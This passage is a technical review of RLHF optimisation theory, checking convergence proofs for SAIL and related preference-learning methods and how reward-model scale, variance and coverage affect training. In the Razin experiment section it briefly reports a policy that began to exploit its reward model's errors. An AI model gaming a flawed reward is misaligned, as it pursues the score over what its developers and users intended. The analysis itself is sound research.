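Chakraborty and colleagues call the usual way of fitting the reward incorrect because it treats the pairs as fixed, but a small example suggests otherwise. Suppose there are two possible responses, a uniform reference policy, β = 0.1 and a true reward gap of 2, so that raters choose the better response 88% of the time. The Gibbs policy for the true reward gives the worse response about twice in a billion draws, so nearly every pair is two copies of the better one. Each such pair is a tie and adds log 2 = 0.693 to the loss whatever the reward. If the estimated gap is 0.15, the policy gives the better response 82% of the time, and the loss is 0.677, which is lower than at the true gap.

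In the two-level problem, the loss is lower at a gap of 0.15 than at the true gap of 2, because the smaller gap produces more pairs with predictable outcomes. With fixed pairs, some of which contain both responses, the loss is lowest at the true gap. Proving that an algorithm solves the two-level problem therefore does not prove that it finds the right policy.

### Earlier guarantees

The upper-level gradient depends on the derivative of the best policy's parameters with respect to the reward. In PARL, this derivative contains the inverse of the lower-level Hessian, which has 4.9·10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion weights. By the theorem, the average squared upper-level gradient falls like 1/T over T rounds. The theorem assumes access to exact first and second derivatives, bounded rewards, policies that vary smoothly, a PL inequality at the lower level, and lower-level Hessian eigenvalues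 that stay a fixed distance away from zero.

Chakraborty and colleagues introduce the last two conditions to avoid assuming strong convexity. But if the eigenvalue condition holds at every θ, it implies strong convexity. In the minimisation form of the problem, all eigenvalues are positive at the minimum. They change continuously with θ, so none can cross the gap around zero, and all stay positive everywhere.

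Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, use a penalty formulation instead. Such methods add a multiple of the policy's shortfall on the lower-level problem to the upper-level loss, so they need only ordinary gradients. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gave the first sample complexity bound for parametrised policies, assuming a PL inequality with a single constant for the whole lower level.

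Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, show that this PL condition can fail for smooth policies with positive probabilities, because a suboptimal stationary point can exist. They derive curvature instead of assuming it. If the feature covariance has full rank at the reference policy, even if not elsewhere, a strong enough penalty on KL(π‖π_ref) makes the lower-level problem strongly convex in a small ball around that policy. Their theorem therefore concerns only the best policy within that ball.

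The table gives the complexity of reaching an expected squared gradient norm of ε, omitting logarithmic factors. The targets differ, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

| Work | Condition on the policy problem | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | PL, eigenvalues away from zero | 1/ε rounds with exact derivatives |
| *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* | PL with one constant | 1/ε³ samples |
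| Gaur and colleagues | Full-rank covariance at the start, strong KL penalty | 1/ε² samples |
| Wu and colleagues | None, because the Gibbs formula solves it | 1/ε² samples |

Wu and colleagues also list a complexity of 1/ε³ for PARL and SAIL. They take that figure from the 2025 bound for the general problem, and neither original paper proves it.

### From two levels to one

Ding and colleagues remove the lower level in the way that DPO removes the reward model. They replace r by β·log(π_θ/π_ref), and the two-level problem becomes

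maximise J_SAIL(θ) = average of log σ(m), with m = β·log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β·log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

This is the DPO objective, except that the average is over pairs drawn from π_θ. Its gradient has two terms. The first is the usual DPO gradient on the current pairs. The second multiplies log σ(m) by the gradient of the pair's log-probability, as in policy gradient with log σ(m) as the reward. This second term raises the probability of pairs whose outcome the model predicts well.

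A further step replaces the rater with the model's own preference probability σ(m) in a fraction λ of cases. This makes the method "self-improving", but it also rewards confidence in either direction. For a fixed pair, the resulting objective is concave in the margin only if λ is at most ½. Above that, it curves upward at margin zero and pushes the model away from indecision, whether or not the data support a preference. Wu and colleagues' theorems cover only the version with external labels. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) covers unreliable labels by taking the worst SAIL loss over all raters within a distance ρ of the assumed one. At ρ = 0, this reduces to the SAIL loss and has the same curvature.

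Ding and colleagues tested three variants. The first relabels recorded pairs with the model's own preferences, the second also generates new responses, and the third generates new responses and labels them with a reward model. On Llama-3-8B, DPO won 39.1% of comparisons against the dataset's preferred responses, as judged by GPT-4. Relabelling alone reduced this to 36.4%, while generating new responses raised it to 50.4% in the second variant and 47.2% in the third. In a sweep on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, training became unstable when the second variant used new pairs more than 30% of the time or weighted the extra gradient above 0.4.

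These results provide little evidence about the extra gradient term itself. The demonstration code in the appendix divides the term by the log-probability of the response, but the derivation has no such division. For a response with log-probability −200, this makes the term 200 times smaller and reverses its sign. If the experiments used the same code, the gain came from fresh responses and labels, not from the derivative of the sampling distribution.

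### Why the model's own data destroy convexity

For fixed pairs and whole-response log-linear policies, log σ(m) is concave in θ. When the policy generates the pairs, the objective also weights each term by π_θ(y₁)·π_θ(y₂), and the product need not be concave. In the two-response example, let θ be the log-odds of the better response. J_SAIL is −0.693 at θ = 0, rises to −0.677 at θ = 1.5, and falls back towards −0.693 as θ grows and the pairs become ties. J_SAIL is therefore not concave in θ, because a concave function can't level off after falling from a peak.

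Let q be the probability of drawing a pair and s the gradient of log q. Differentiating J_SAIL twice gives four terms, each averaged over labelled pairs. The last column gives their values at the start of training for a second example, which has three responses with a single feature equal to −1, 0 and 1, a uniform reference policy at θ = 0, and β = 0.1. Raters prefer either outer response to the middle one with probability σ(1) = 0.73 and are indifferent between the outer two. Raters might have these preferences if the feature is length and they like both short answers and long, thorough ones better than those in between.

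| Term | Effect on the curvature of J_SAIL | Value |
|---|---|---|
| s·sᵀ·log σ(m) | Downward, since log σ(m) is negative | −0.924 |
| (Hessian of log q)·log σ(m) | Upward, as a product of two negative factors | +0.924 |
| s times the gradient of log σ(m), plus its transpose | Either | +0.0205 |
| Hessian of log σ(m) | Downward, as in ordinary DPO | −0.0033 |

With fixed data, only the last term appears. At the reference policy, every margin is zero, so log σ(m) is the same for all pairs and the first two terms cancel. The third term then determines the sign of the sum. It is positive in any direction in which the preferred responses are more spread out than the rejected ones. In the example, the sum is +0.0172, so J_SAIL curves upward at the reference policy.

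### The local theorem

The theorems assume a log-linear policy with features of length at most 1 and a Fisher matrix whose eigenvalues are at least some μ_F > 0, which a language model's output layer can satisfy only outside its flat directions. Let B be the largest allowed distance from the starting parameters. The first theorem states that J_SAIL is strongly concave as long as

log(2 + e^(2βB) + e^(−2βB)) − e^(2βB) > 0,

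which holds for βB below about 0.174.

No margin in this region can exceed 2βB, or about 0.35. At that margin, the model gives the rater's choice a probability of only 59%. The models that Ding and colleagues trained reached average margins between 3.1 and 4.3 on held-out pairs, about ten times the limit.

The three-response example shows that the theorem fails even inside this region. It satisfies all the assumptions, with βB only 0.05, but J_SAIL is −0.6931 at θ = 0 and −0.6912 at both θ = 0.5 and θ = −0.5. A concave function can't be lower at the midpoint than at both ends. The PL inequality also fails, because the gradient at θ = 0 is zero by symmetry even though the point is a local minimum. Exact gradient ascent from the reference policy would therefore never move.

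The error is a sign in the appendix. The proof bounds the four terms separately. For the second, which works against concavity, it correctly derives a negative lower bound on the contribution to −∇²J_SAIL, but then rewrites the bound as a positive one. With the sign corrected, the expression in the condition becomes

−2βB − e^(2βB),

which is never above −1. The argument then proves no concavity for any B, however small.

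### Adding the other KL direction

Wu and colleagues motivate their method, SAIL-RevKL, by the narrowness of the local region. They maximise

J_γ(θ) = J_SAIL(θ) − γ·KL(π_ref‖π_θ),

averaged over prompts. For log-linear policies, the Hessian of this KL term is exactly the Fisher matrix F(θ), so the penalty adds downward curvature of at least γ·μ_F in every direction.

This idea survives the sign error, because a large enough γ outweighs any bounded upward curvature. In the three-response example, any γ above 0.026 makes J_γ curve downward at the start. The disagreement is about how large γ has to be in general. The published condition is

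γ > 4·e^(2βB) − 4·log(2 + e^(2βB) + e^(−2βB)).

The largest γ in the paper's output-layer experiments is 0.1, which raises the limit on βB only from 0.174 to 0.184. At βB = 1, γ must exceed 20.5.

Correcting the sign changes these figures. So does correcting a second error, in which the proof applies a factor of 2 that the average over labelled pairs already contains. With both corrections, the condition becomes γ > 4βB + 2·e^(2βB), so γ must exceed 2 however small the ball is.

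A better proof gives much smaller values. The first two terms in the Hessian would cancel at every θ if log σ(m) were the same for all pairs, because the probabilities of all labelled pairs always sum to one. Only the deviation of log σ(m) from −log 2 matters, and this deviation is at most about 2βB. Keeping the two terms together, one finds that the upward curvature of J_SAIL is at most

4β·(B + σ(2βB))·F(θ).

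Any γ above 4β·(B + 1) is therefore sufficient. The table compares the three thresholds for β = 0.1.

| βB | Largest possible margin | γ, as published | γ, same proof corrected | γ, terms kept together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.8 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4.4 | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 20.5 | 18.8 | 4.4 |
| 1.65 | 3.3 | 95 | 61 | 7.0 |

The last row corresponds to the margins in Ding and colleagues' DPO runs. Even the smallest threshold in that row is 70 times the largest γ in the output-layer experiments.

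A γ of this size also leaves little room for learning. J_SAIL starts at −log 2 and can't exceed zero, so the best penalised policy satisfies

KL(π_ref‖π) ≤ (log 2)/γ.

For γ = 20.5 this is 0.034 for a whole response. By Pinsker's inequality, training to the optimum then changes the probability of any kind of response by at most 13 percentage points, averaged over prompts. For γ = 4.4 the limit is 28 points. In the three-response example with γ = 0.1, the penalised objective is highest at the reference policy, so training to the optimum would leave the model unchanged.

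Another theorem in the paper bounds the bias from the penalty. If θ* maximises J_SAIL inside the ball and μ is the strong-concavity constant of J_γ, the penalised solution lies within

γ·G/μ

of θ*, where G bounds the gradient of the KL term at θ*. Wu and colleagues present this as a mathematically bounded price for good curvature. But G is at least μ_F times the distance from the starting point to θ*, and beyond βB = 0.174 the paper's μ is smaller than γ·μ_F. The bound is then always larger than the distance from the starting point to θ*. An untrained model would satisfy it too.

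### An assumed smoothness constant

The rates also depend on L. The appendix derives a valid one from the log-linear assumption:

L = 40·log(1 + e^(2βB)) + 32β + 2β² + γ.

For β = 0.1, βB = 1 and γ = 20.5, this is 109. Wu and colleagues say that the derived constant is too large to give a meaningful global rate, so they assume that L is sufficiently small.

One can't choose L in this way. Once the features, the preferences, β, γ and the ball are fixed, so is the smallest valid L, and a theorem that assumes a smaller one applies to no policy in the class. The derived constant is loose, though. Keeping the first two Hessian terms together again, one gets

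L ≤ γ + 4β·(B + 1) + β²/2,

or about 25 in the same case. So a proof could have replaced most of the assumption.

The assumption matters because of the theorem on function values. After each step of size η, it bounds the new gap by the old gap times

(L/μ)·(1 − 2ημ + η²L²),

plus a noise term. The best step size is μ/L², and the factor is then L/μ − μ/L. This is below 1 only if L/μ is less than (1 + √5)/2, about 1.62. At L/μ = 2 the factor is 1.5, and the bound grows by half at every step.

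A condition number below 1.62 would require nearly the same curvature in every direction and at every point of the ball. With two or more features, the paper's constants always give a larger condition number. If the feature vectors have d entries and length at most 1, the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix is at most 1/d, and dividing the derived L by the published μ gives a ratio above d.

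The problem comes from how the proof converts between distances and gaps. It first shows that the expected squared distance to the optimum shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ημ + η²L², apart from noise. This factor is below 1 for any L/μ if η is less than 2μ/L² (the paper states the limit as 2μ/L). The proof then converts the distance into a gap and back at every step, which introduces a factor of L/μ each time. Converting once at the end avoids this. For L/μ = 10, the best distance factor is 0.99, and a thousandfold reduction takes 688 steps. The standard analysis with a step size of 1/L gives a factor of 0.9 and 66 steps. It also covers an optimum on the boundary of the ball, where the paper's conversion fails.

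The repaired theorem still gives linear convergence down to a noise floor, and reaching a gap of ε still takes on the order of (1/ε)·log(1/ε) samples. If γ is twice the threshold 4β(B + 1), the condition number is at most about 3/μ_F. With 4,096 features, μ_F can't exceed 1/4,096, so even in the best case the theorem guarantees a thousandfold reduction only after about 85,000 steps. A realistic μ_F would be smaller, since the only general lower bound on it shrinks exponentially with B.

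The theorems also require sampled gradients to equal the gradient of J_γ on average, which conflicts with the published algorithm. The algorithm draws responses from the current policy, computes the loss on them and differentiates that loss. Read literally, this omits the derivative of the sampling distribution, the term that distinguishes SAIL from online DPO. The omission might help, because in the two-response example the remaining DPO gradient is zero at the Gibbs policy for the true reward, while the full gradient leads to the policy that gives the better response only 82% of the time.

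### Stationary points for general policies

The appendix also contains a result that needs neither log-linear policies nor a full-rank Fisher matrix. It assumes only that J_SAIL is L-smooth and that the sampled gradients are unbiased with bounded variance v. Since J_SAIL starts at −log 2 and can't rise above zero, the total improvement is at most log 2. For a step size η of at most 1/(2L), the average squared gradient norm over T steps (in its projected form) is then at most

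8·(log 2)/(ηT) + 6v/(batch size).

Reaching a squared norm of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples. For L = 30 and ε = 0.0001, that is about 6.7 million steps with 120,000·v response pairs each.

The proof is sound given its assumptions, and the theorem is the only guarantee in the paper that could apply to a full network, if the network's objective is smooth. But it guarantees very little. In the three-response example, the reference policy is a local minimum of the objective, where the gradient is already zero, so the theorem's conclusion holds before training begins.

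### The experiments

Wu and colleagues compare their method with SAIL and with PEBBLE, an earlier algorithm for learning from preferences, on four simulated control tasks. They report effect sizes, which divide the difference in reward by its variation across runs. These range from 0.35 to 0.58 against PEBBLE. The effect sizes against SAIL are 0.43 for opening a door, 0.87 for walking, 0.09 for standing and 0.46 for running. All eight favour the new method, but the paper doesn't state the number of runs. With five runs per method, even an effect of 0.87 would not be statistically significant.

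The main language-model experiments use LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to a network's weights. GPT-4 compares each answer with the dataset's preferred response. The table gives the percentage of wins, with ties in brackets.

| Model and dataset | DPO | SAIL | SAIL-RevKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 26 (14) | 29 (0) | 43 (6) |
| Qwen 0.5B, UltraFeedback | 0 (7) | 1 (8) | 3 (18) |
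| Phi-3 3.8B, UltraFeedback | 11 (15) | 15 (60) | 30 (40) |
| Llama-3 8B, UltraFeedback | 22 (24) | 23 (29) | 34 (29) |

SAIL-RevKL wins most often in every row. On Phi-3, however, it also loses more often than SAIL, 30% against 25%, and its average score is slightly worse. If the percentages, which are all whole numbers, come from 100 prompts each, the standard error of a difference such as 34% against 23% is about 6 points, so that result is suggestive but not conclusive.

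To match the theory more closely, Wu and colleagues also freeze each network and train only its output layer. For these runs, the table gives wins and losses in percent.

| Model | DPO | SAIL | γ = 0.001 | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 1 / 91 | 1 / 93 | 3 / 91 | 4 / 86 | 3 / 83 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 13 / 37 | 16 / 40 | 16 / 40 | 21 / 43 | 23 / 43 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0 / 93 | 5 / 69 | 7 / 67 | 7 / 58 | 13 / 59 |

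A larger γ mostly helps. For Phi-3, it turns ties into wins, along with a few losses. For the other two models, it mainly reduces losses.

Wu and colleagues describe the output-layer runs as evidence matched to their theory. The setting is closer to the theory than LoRA is, but such a model is log-linear for each token, while the proofs need it to be log-linear for whole responses. The values of γ are also far too small to meet the corrected conditions unless β is very small, and the paper reports neither β nor the radius of the ball. Final win rates don't test the theorem. A test would measure the curvature of J_γ, or track the gap to the optimum from step to step and compare it with the predicted rate.

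The experiments give the method moderate support but don't show why it works. The penalty KL(π_ref‖π) acts as an imitation loss on the reference model's own texts, so it may help by keeping the model's answers fluent rather than by improving curvature. Adding the same penalty to ordinary DPO, whose loss on fixed pairs doesn't have SAIL's sampling terms, would help to separate these two explanations.

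## Whether real reward models meet the assumptions

The theorems so far assume that the reward is bounded, and they often also assume that it is linear in fixed features. The reward models developers use are transformers with billions of trained weights. Boundedness is easy to satisfy, but linearity holds only in a narrow sense. Neither property prevents the objective from being nearly flat where training starts.

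### What the policy objective requires of a reward

When developers train a policy by sampling, the reward model scores only finished texts. The expected reward is Σπ_θ(y)·r(y), where each r(y) is a fixed number, so differentiating with respect to θ never differentiates the reward network. The Hessian is Σr(y)·∇²π_θ(y). Since the probabilities always sum to one, the matrices ∇²π_θ(y) sum to zero, and subtracting the midpoint of the reward range from every r(y) leaves the Hessian unchanged. The reward therefore contributes a factor of at most R/2 to the smoothness constant, as it did for logits, even if the reward model's score jumps when one comma changes. The rest of the constant depends on the policy class.

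The smoothness of the reward network matters when gradients pass through it, which ordinary policy-gradient training does not require. Some methods replace discrete tokens with continuous mixtures to differentiate the score with respect to the text. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, use Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which relies on such derivatives to search for texts with extreme scores.

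For common architectures, R is finite. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, writes the score as r = w·h + b, where h is the network's final hidden state after a normalisation step. The normalisation limits the length of h, so w·h can't exceed a fixed multiple of the length of w.

### Reward range and β

A wide reward range does much more harm to conditioning and coverage than to smoothness. Dividing J by β doesn't move its maximum and turns the reward into r/β, so the relevant quantity is the ratio R/β. The reward's contribution to the smoothness constant of J/β grows only linearly with this ratio. But the Gibbs policy can change the odds between two responses by a factor of up to e^(R/β), and the same exponential appears in the worst-case PL constants for logits and in Foster and colleagues' lower bound on the number of samples.

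Nadaf measured the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses on about 695 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The table shows what such gaps mean at β = 0.1, with two artificial cases for comparison.

| Reward | Gap | Gap/β | Factor by which the Gibbs policy changes the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B, safety pairs | 9.4 | 94 | 7·10⁴⁰ |
| Skywork 8B, correctness pairs | 4.5 | 45 | 3·10¹⁹ |
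| Any reward clipped to [−1, 1], largest gap | 2 | 20 | 5·10⁸ |
| 1 for a correct answer, 0 otherwise | 1 | 10 | 22,000 |
| ArmoRM 8B, safety pairs | 0.10 | 1 | 2.7 |
| ArmoRM 8B, correctness pairs | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

ArmoRM combines 19 separate scores, and Nadaf's library averages them by default, so its gaps may differ somewhat from those of the model's own output. But the difference in scale also appears in a test by Christian and colleagues, who gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each vocabulary as a reply. The variance of the scores was 5.7 for the same Skywork model and below 0.001 for ArmoRM. On the safety pairs, β = 0.1 with ArmoRM is about as strict as β = 9.4 with Skywork, so a KL weight gives little indication of how far the policy may move unless the scale of the reward is also reported.

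The full range of scores is much wider than a typical difference. A 2-billion-parameter model in the same experiment gave replies scores from −9.6 to 4.6, a range of about ten standard deviations. Constants that depend on R reflect the most extreme texts, so they can be too pessimistic for the responses a policy actually produces.

### Clipping and standardising

Clipping scores to [−1, 1] guarantees R ≤ 2, but it also gives the same reward to all responses that score beyond the same limit. The Skywork model's scores for one-token replies average −18.7, with a standard deviation of 2.4. Clipping those raw scores would give nearly every reply a reward of −1 and leave the policy almost nothing to learn from, so developers have to centre the scores first.

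Dividing all scores by a constant s is the same as multiplying β by s. The rescaling makes values of β comparable between reward models but doesn't improve conditioning any more than raising β would.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) standardises rewards more aggressively. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts their mean reward and divides by their standard deviation. No standardised reward in a group of G can exceed √(G − 1), which is about 2.6 for G = 8. But the divisor depends on the policy, and this changes the objective. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, the policy succeeds on a prompt with probability p, and the group is large. The reward part of the gradient is then ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p) rather than of p. This objective is still smooth, since its curvature as a function of the log-odds of success is at most 0.125, compared with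 0.096 for p itself.

The effective KL weight on a prompt, relative to the reward, also becomes β·√(p(1 − p)), which is β/2 at p = 0.5 and about β/10 at p = 0.01. GRPO therefore doesn't maximise J with a single β, so theorems about J don't transfer to it unchanged.

### A linear head on a trained network

Under Nadaf's formula, every such reward model is linear in its final hidden state. Whether this justifies the linear-reward assumption depends on when the features are fixed. If developers freeze the network and train only the head, fitting is convex, as described in the section on reward-fitting losses. In ordinary reward training, the network's weights also change, so the data determine both the head's weights w and the features h.

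The reward model's features are also fixed once reward training ends, and the learned reward is then exactly linear in them. But the policy is a different network with different hidden states, so its class might not contain the Gibbs policy. The true reward, which raters' choices reflect, might not be linear in the learned features either.

Nadaf also examined where the preference arises by projecting the hidden state after each layer onto w, which gives a running score. In Skywork, the gap between the two responses' scores reaches half its final size only about 90% of the way through the 32 layers. In ArmoRM, this happens between 64% and 78% of the way through. Earlier layers could still hold the information along other directions.

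A second experiment shows more directly that these reward models are linear only in their last step. The final score is an exact sum of contributions from the network's components, but a component's contribution doesn't predict how much swapping its activity between the two responses changes the score. The average rank correlation is −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) drop the fixed-feature assumption in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*. In their model, the input is a d-dimensional Gaussian vector and the true reward is a polynomial of its projection onto one hidden direction. They first train a two-layer network to learn this direction, giving more weight to high-reward examples. They then freeze the first layer and fit a linear readout. The fixed-feature assumption holds only in this second stage.

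In the favourable case, the first stage needs a number of samples proportional to d, up to logarithms, to find the direction roughly. For d = 4,096, a linear model over fixed features would need about 8.4 million quadratic features to represent every quadratic function, although the hidden direction has only 4,096 entries. A theorem for fixed features can therefore overstate the number of parameters needed, because it leaves out feature learning, and understate the difficulty of optimisation, because it leaves out the non-convex stage. The model of Higuchi and colleagues is itself far from language, since its inputs are Gaussian and its raters give numerical scores instead of comparisons.

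### Rank and coverage

Many of the theorems also assume that the covariance of the features has full rank. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) argues that the covariance of a transformer's features is positive definite as long as the samples don't all lie in a hyperplane. That condition is almost the same as assuming full rank. The paper also says that the feature space has more dimensions than the "intrinsic rank" of the data. If "intrinsic rank" means the ordinary rank of the feature matrix, then the covariance does not have full rank.

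Li and colleagues argue that limited prompt diversity leaves the features on a low-dimensional manifold. The feature covariance can still have full rank, because a curved manifold can span the whole space. For example, four points on the curve (t, t², t³) can have a full-rank covariance.

Knowing the rank of the feature covariance would be of little use on its own, because the bounds depend on the smallest eigenvalue. Suppose features of length at most 1 have 4,096 dimensions and their covariance has eigenvalues proportional to 1/k². The covariance has full rank, but its smallest eigenvalue is at most 3.6·10⁻⁸, about 6,700 times smaller than if all the eigenvalues were equal. Neither argument gives an eigenvalue for an actual reward model.

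Testing reward models on both a dataset's responses and the policy's own gives better evidence on coverage. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on comparisons from UltraFeedback, a standard dataset, relabelled with ArmoRM as the true reward. It ordered 76% of the dataset's pairs correctly, but only 59% of pairs written by the policy it was meant to train. Training on the policy's own responses instead raised accuracy on the policy's pairs to 66% and lowered accuracy on the dataset's pairs to 63%. Coverage of a dataset therefore doesn't guarantee coverage of the responses that matter for J.

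### The cost of misspecification

If some linear reward is within ε of the true one for every possible text, the constant error in the bound of Nika and colleagues is 2ε. A learner that finds this linear reward can overrate the policy it chooses by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε, which add up to 2ε.

Even if some linear reward is within ε of the true reward, the learner may fit a different one. Suppose three responses have a single feature x equal to 0, 0.1 and 1, and true rewards of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.40. The line 0.5 − 0.1x is within ε = 0.01 of all three. If raters compare only the first two responses, the fitted slope is +0.1, and the learner favours the third. It then loses 0.10, or 10ε, whereas using the close line would lose at most 2ε. Poor coverage can therefore amplify misspecification, and the published constant does not account for this.

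By the quadratic bound from the section on rewards, an error of at most ε lowers J by at most ε²/(2β). This bound is below 2ε only if ε is less than 4β. At β = 0.1 the threshold is 0.4, which is small compared with Skywork's gaps but larger than any of ArmoRM's.

Real reward models make substantial errors. Christian and colleagues had the same ten models rank over 7,000 things, people and concepts that website visitors had compared in pairs. The average rank correlation between two models (Kendall's τ) was 0.55, so two models ordered about 22% of pairs differently on average. If there is one true ranking, one of the two models is wrong each time they disagree, so the ten models misorder at least 11% of pairs on average. Their average correlation with the visitors' ranking was 0.29. The task is unlike the conversations these models were trained on, so the error may be smaller in normal use.

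Christian and colleagues also found that most of the models give higher scores to more frequent words, although controlling for sentiment weakens the effect for positive prompts. Frequent words are usually also likely under the reference policy. As shown for logits, conditioning is worst when the reward and the reference policy favour the same responses, so besides distorting the target, this bias tends to make optimisation harder.

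*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) treats rewards as noisy and compares ten reward models' scores for the same response. In one of its examples, ignoring the uncertainty gives a 39% chance of ending up with a worse policy than the initial one, and accounting for it reduces that chance to 0.15%. Raw scores from separately trained models can exaggerate the noise because each model's zero point is arbitrary. In Christian and colleagues' experiment, average scores ranged from −30 to 17.

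The Bradley–Terry model can also be wrong, for instance when raters have different tastes. A more realistic model's loss can lack curvature if the data contain only comparisons. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response a mean reward and a variance, but comparisons alone can't identify both. If rewards are independent and normally distributed, the probability of preferring one response depends on the difference in means divided by the combined standard deviation, so doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves the probability unchanged. The paper adds two coarse labels as anchors and proves that they give the expected loss the quadratic curvature it otherwise lacks. The method remained effective with half the anchor data.

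### Smooth but flat

The slope of the expected reward in any direction is the covariance, under the policy, between the reward and the derivative of log π in that direction, so it can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. The gradient is therefore small if all the responses a policy is likely to produce have nearly the same reward, even if some rare response with a much higher reward makes R large.

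A small gradient at the start could still grow quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that it doesn't, because the higher derivatives shrink along with it. They study gradient ascent with infinitesimal steps. For rewards between −1 and 1 and any β up to 10, the time needed to raise the expected reward by γ is at least

(1 − e^(−γ/9)) / (8·ℓ²·K²·Var^(1/3)),

where ℓ is the maximum length of a response, K bounds how strongly the logits react to the weights, and Var is the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over prompts. The bound holds for any differentiable network that produces tokens through a softmax, and for the true reward as well as the one used in training.

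For ℓ = 500, K = 1, γ = 0.1 and a variance of 0.1, the bound is about 10⁻⁸, a hundredth of a single step at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The variance must fall eightfold for the bound to double. The theorem shows that training time goes to infinity as the variance goes to zero, but it doesn't predict the training time of an actual model.

A second theorem, for free logits, shows that for any initial policy there is a reward model that ranks every pair correctly but makes training arbitrarily slow, and another that ranks almost every pair wrongly but makes training fast. The second model gives one good response a far higher reward than all others. The guarantee of fast training requires a very small KL weight β. For example, β must be below about 5·10⁻¹⁰ when texts have 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, a good response has probability 1%, the average true reward is 0 and the target is 0.5.

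Razin and colleagues also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia language model with several reward models normalised to the same scale. They trained five of these on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and UltraFeedback. A sixth was the true reward with smaller differences between responses but the same ranking.

| Reward used in training | Variance under the initial policy | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
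|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Learned from UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward. This advantage disappeared with longer training, as the policy began to exploit the model's errors.

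Across the six reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in the reward used for training after one epoch, and 0.83 with the increase in the true reward. With only six points, the 0.83 correlation has a p-value of about 0.04. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. In a separate test of public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own score, but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate. The best reward model also depended on which language model it was training. So a reward model needs both accuracy and variance, and one can measure variance only for a particular policy.

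A nearly constant reward makes the objective smoother, so the smoothness assumption is easy to meet. But smoothness alone guarantees only that training reaches a point with a small gradient, and a flat starting point already has one. A larger learning rate fixes the problem if the reward variance is small only because the rewards are on a small scale. It helps less if the policy rarely produces the responses whose rewards differ, because those responses seldom appear in the training samples.

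*MMR1* (2025) states a converse, the "Variance–Progress Theorem", by which the expected improvement is at least a constant times the reward variance. The constant depends on the model and can be very small. With free logits and N equally likely responses, half with reward 1 and half with reward 0, the variance is 0.25 for every N, but the squared gradient is 1/(4N). The paper also omits the KL penalty, wrongly claiming that it only rescales constants. In the running example of three responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2, the reward variance under the Gibbs policy is 0.73 at β = 1, but J cannot be improved. With a penalty, the relevant quantity is the variance of r − β·log(π/π_ref), which is zero at that policy.

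### Verifiable rewards

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic check that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. R is then exactly 1 and needs no estimation. The reward is also linear in a single feature that marks correct answers, but a policy can't use that feature without solving the problem.

The Gibbs policy multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). If the reference policy solves a problem with probability p = 10⁻⁶, the optimal policy solves it 2% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.8% at β = 0.05. Even an excellent optimal policy may be hard to reach, because the reward variance at the start of training is p(1 − p), or about 10⁻⁶.

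With GRPO, a group of answers gives no reward signal if all are right or all are wrong. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of G answers contains both right and wrong ones as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is the probability that an answer is right. The last two columns show how the size of the expected gradient scales with p, without and with standardisation. The factor with standardisation, √(p(1 − p)), comes from *Goldilocks RL* (2026).

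| Success probability p | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 64 | p(1 − p) | √(p(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 100% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 8% | 47% | 0.0099 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6% | 0.0010 | 0.03 |

Standardising slows the decline of the gradient but doesn't stop it. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) finds that, at the worst point of training, 85% of groups carried no gradient. Raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 2 doesn't help, because the rewards within each of these groups are still identical. If the loss includes a KL penalty, it still acts on these groups, so their only effect is to pull the policy back towards the reference.

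*SCOPE-RL* (2026) tracks the share of prompts whose sampled rewards vary at all. According to *COPO* (2025), identical rewards tend to become more common during training, as the model masters the easy prompts and continues to fail the hard ones. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters out groups with identical rewards, which saves computation but provides no signal on the hard prompts.

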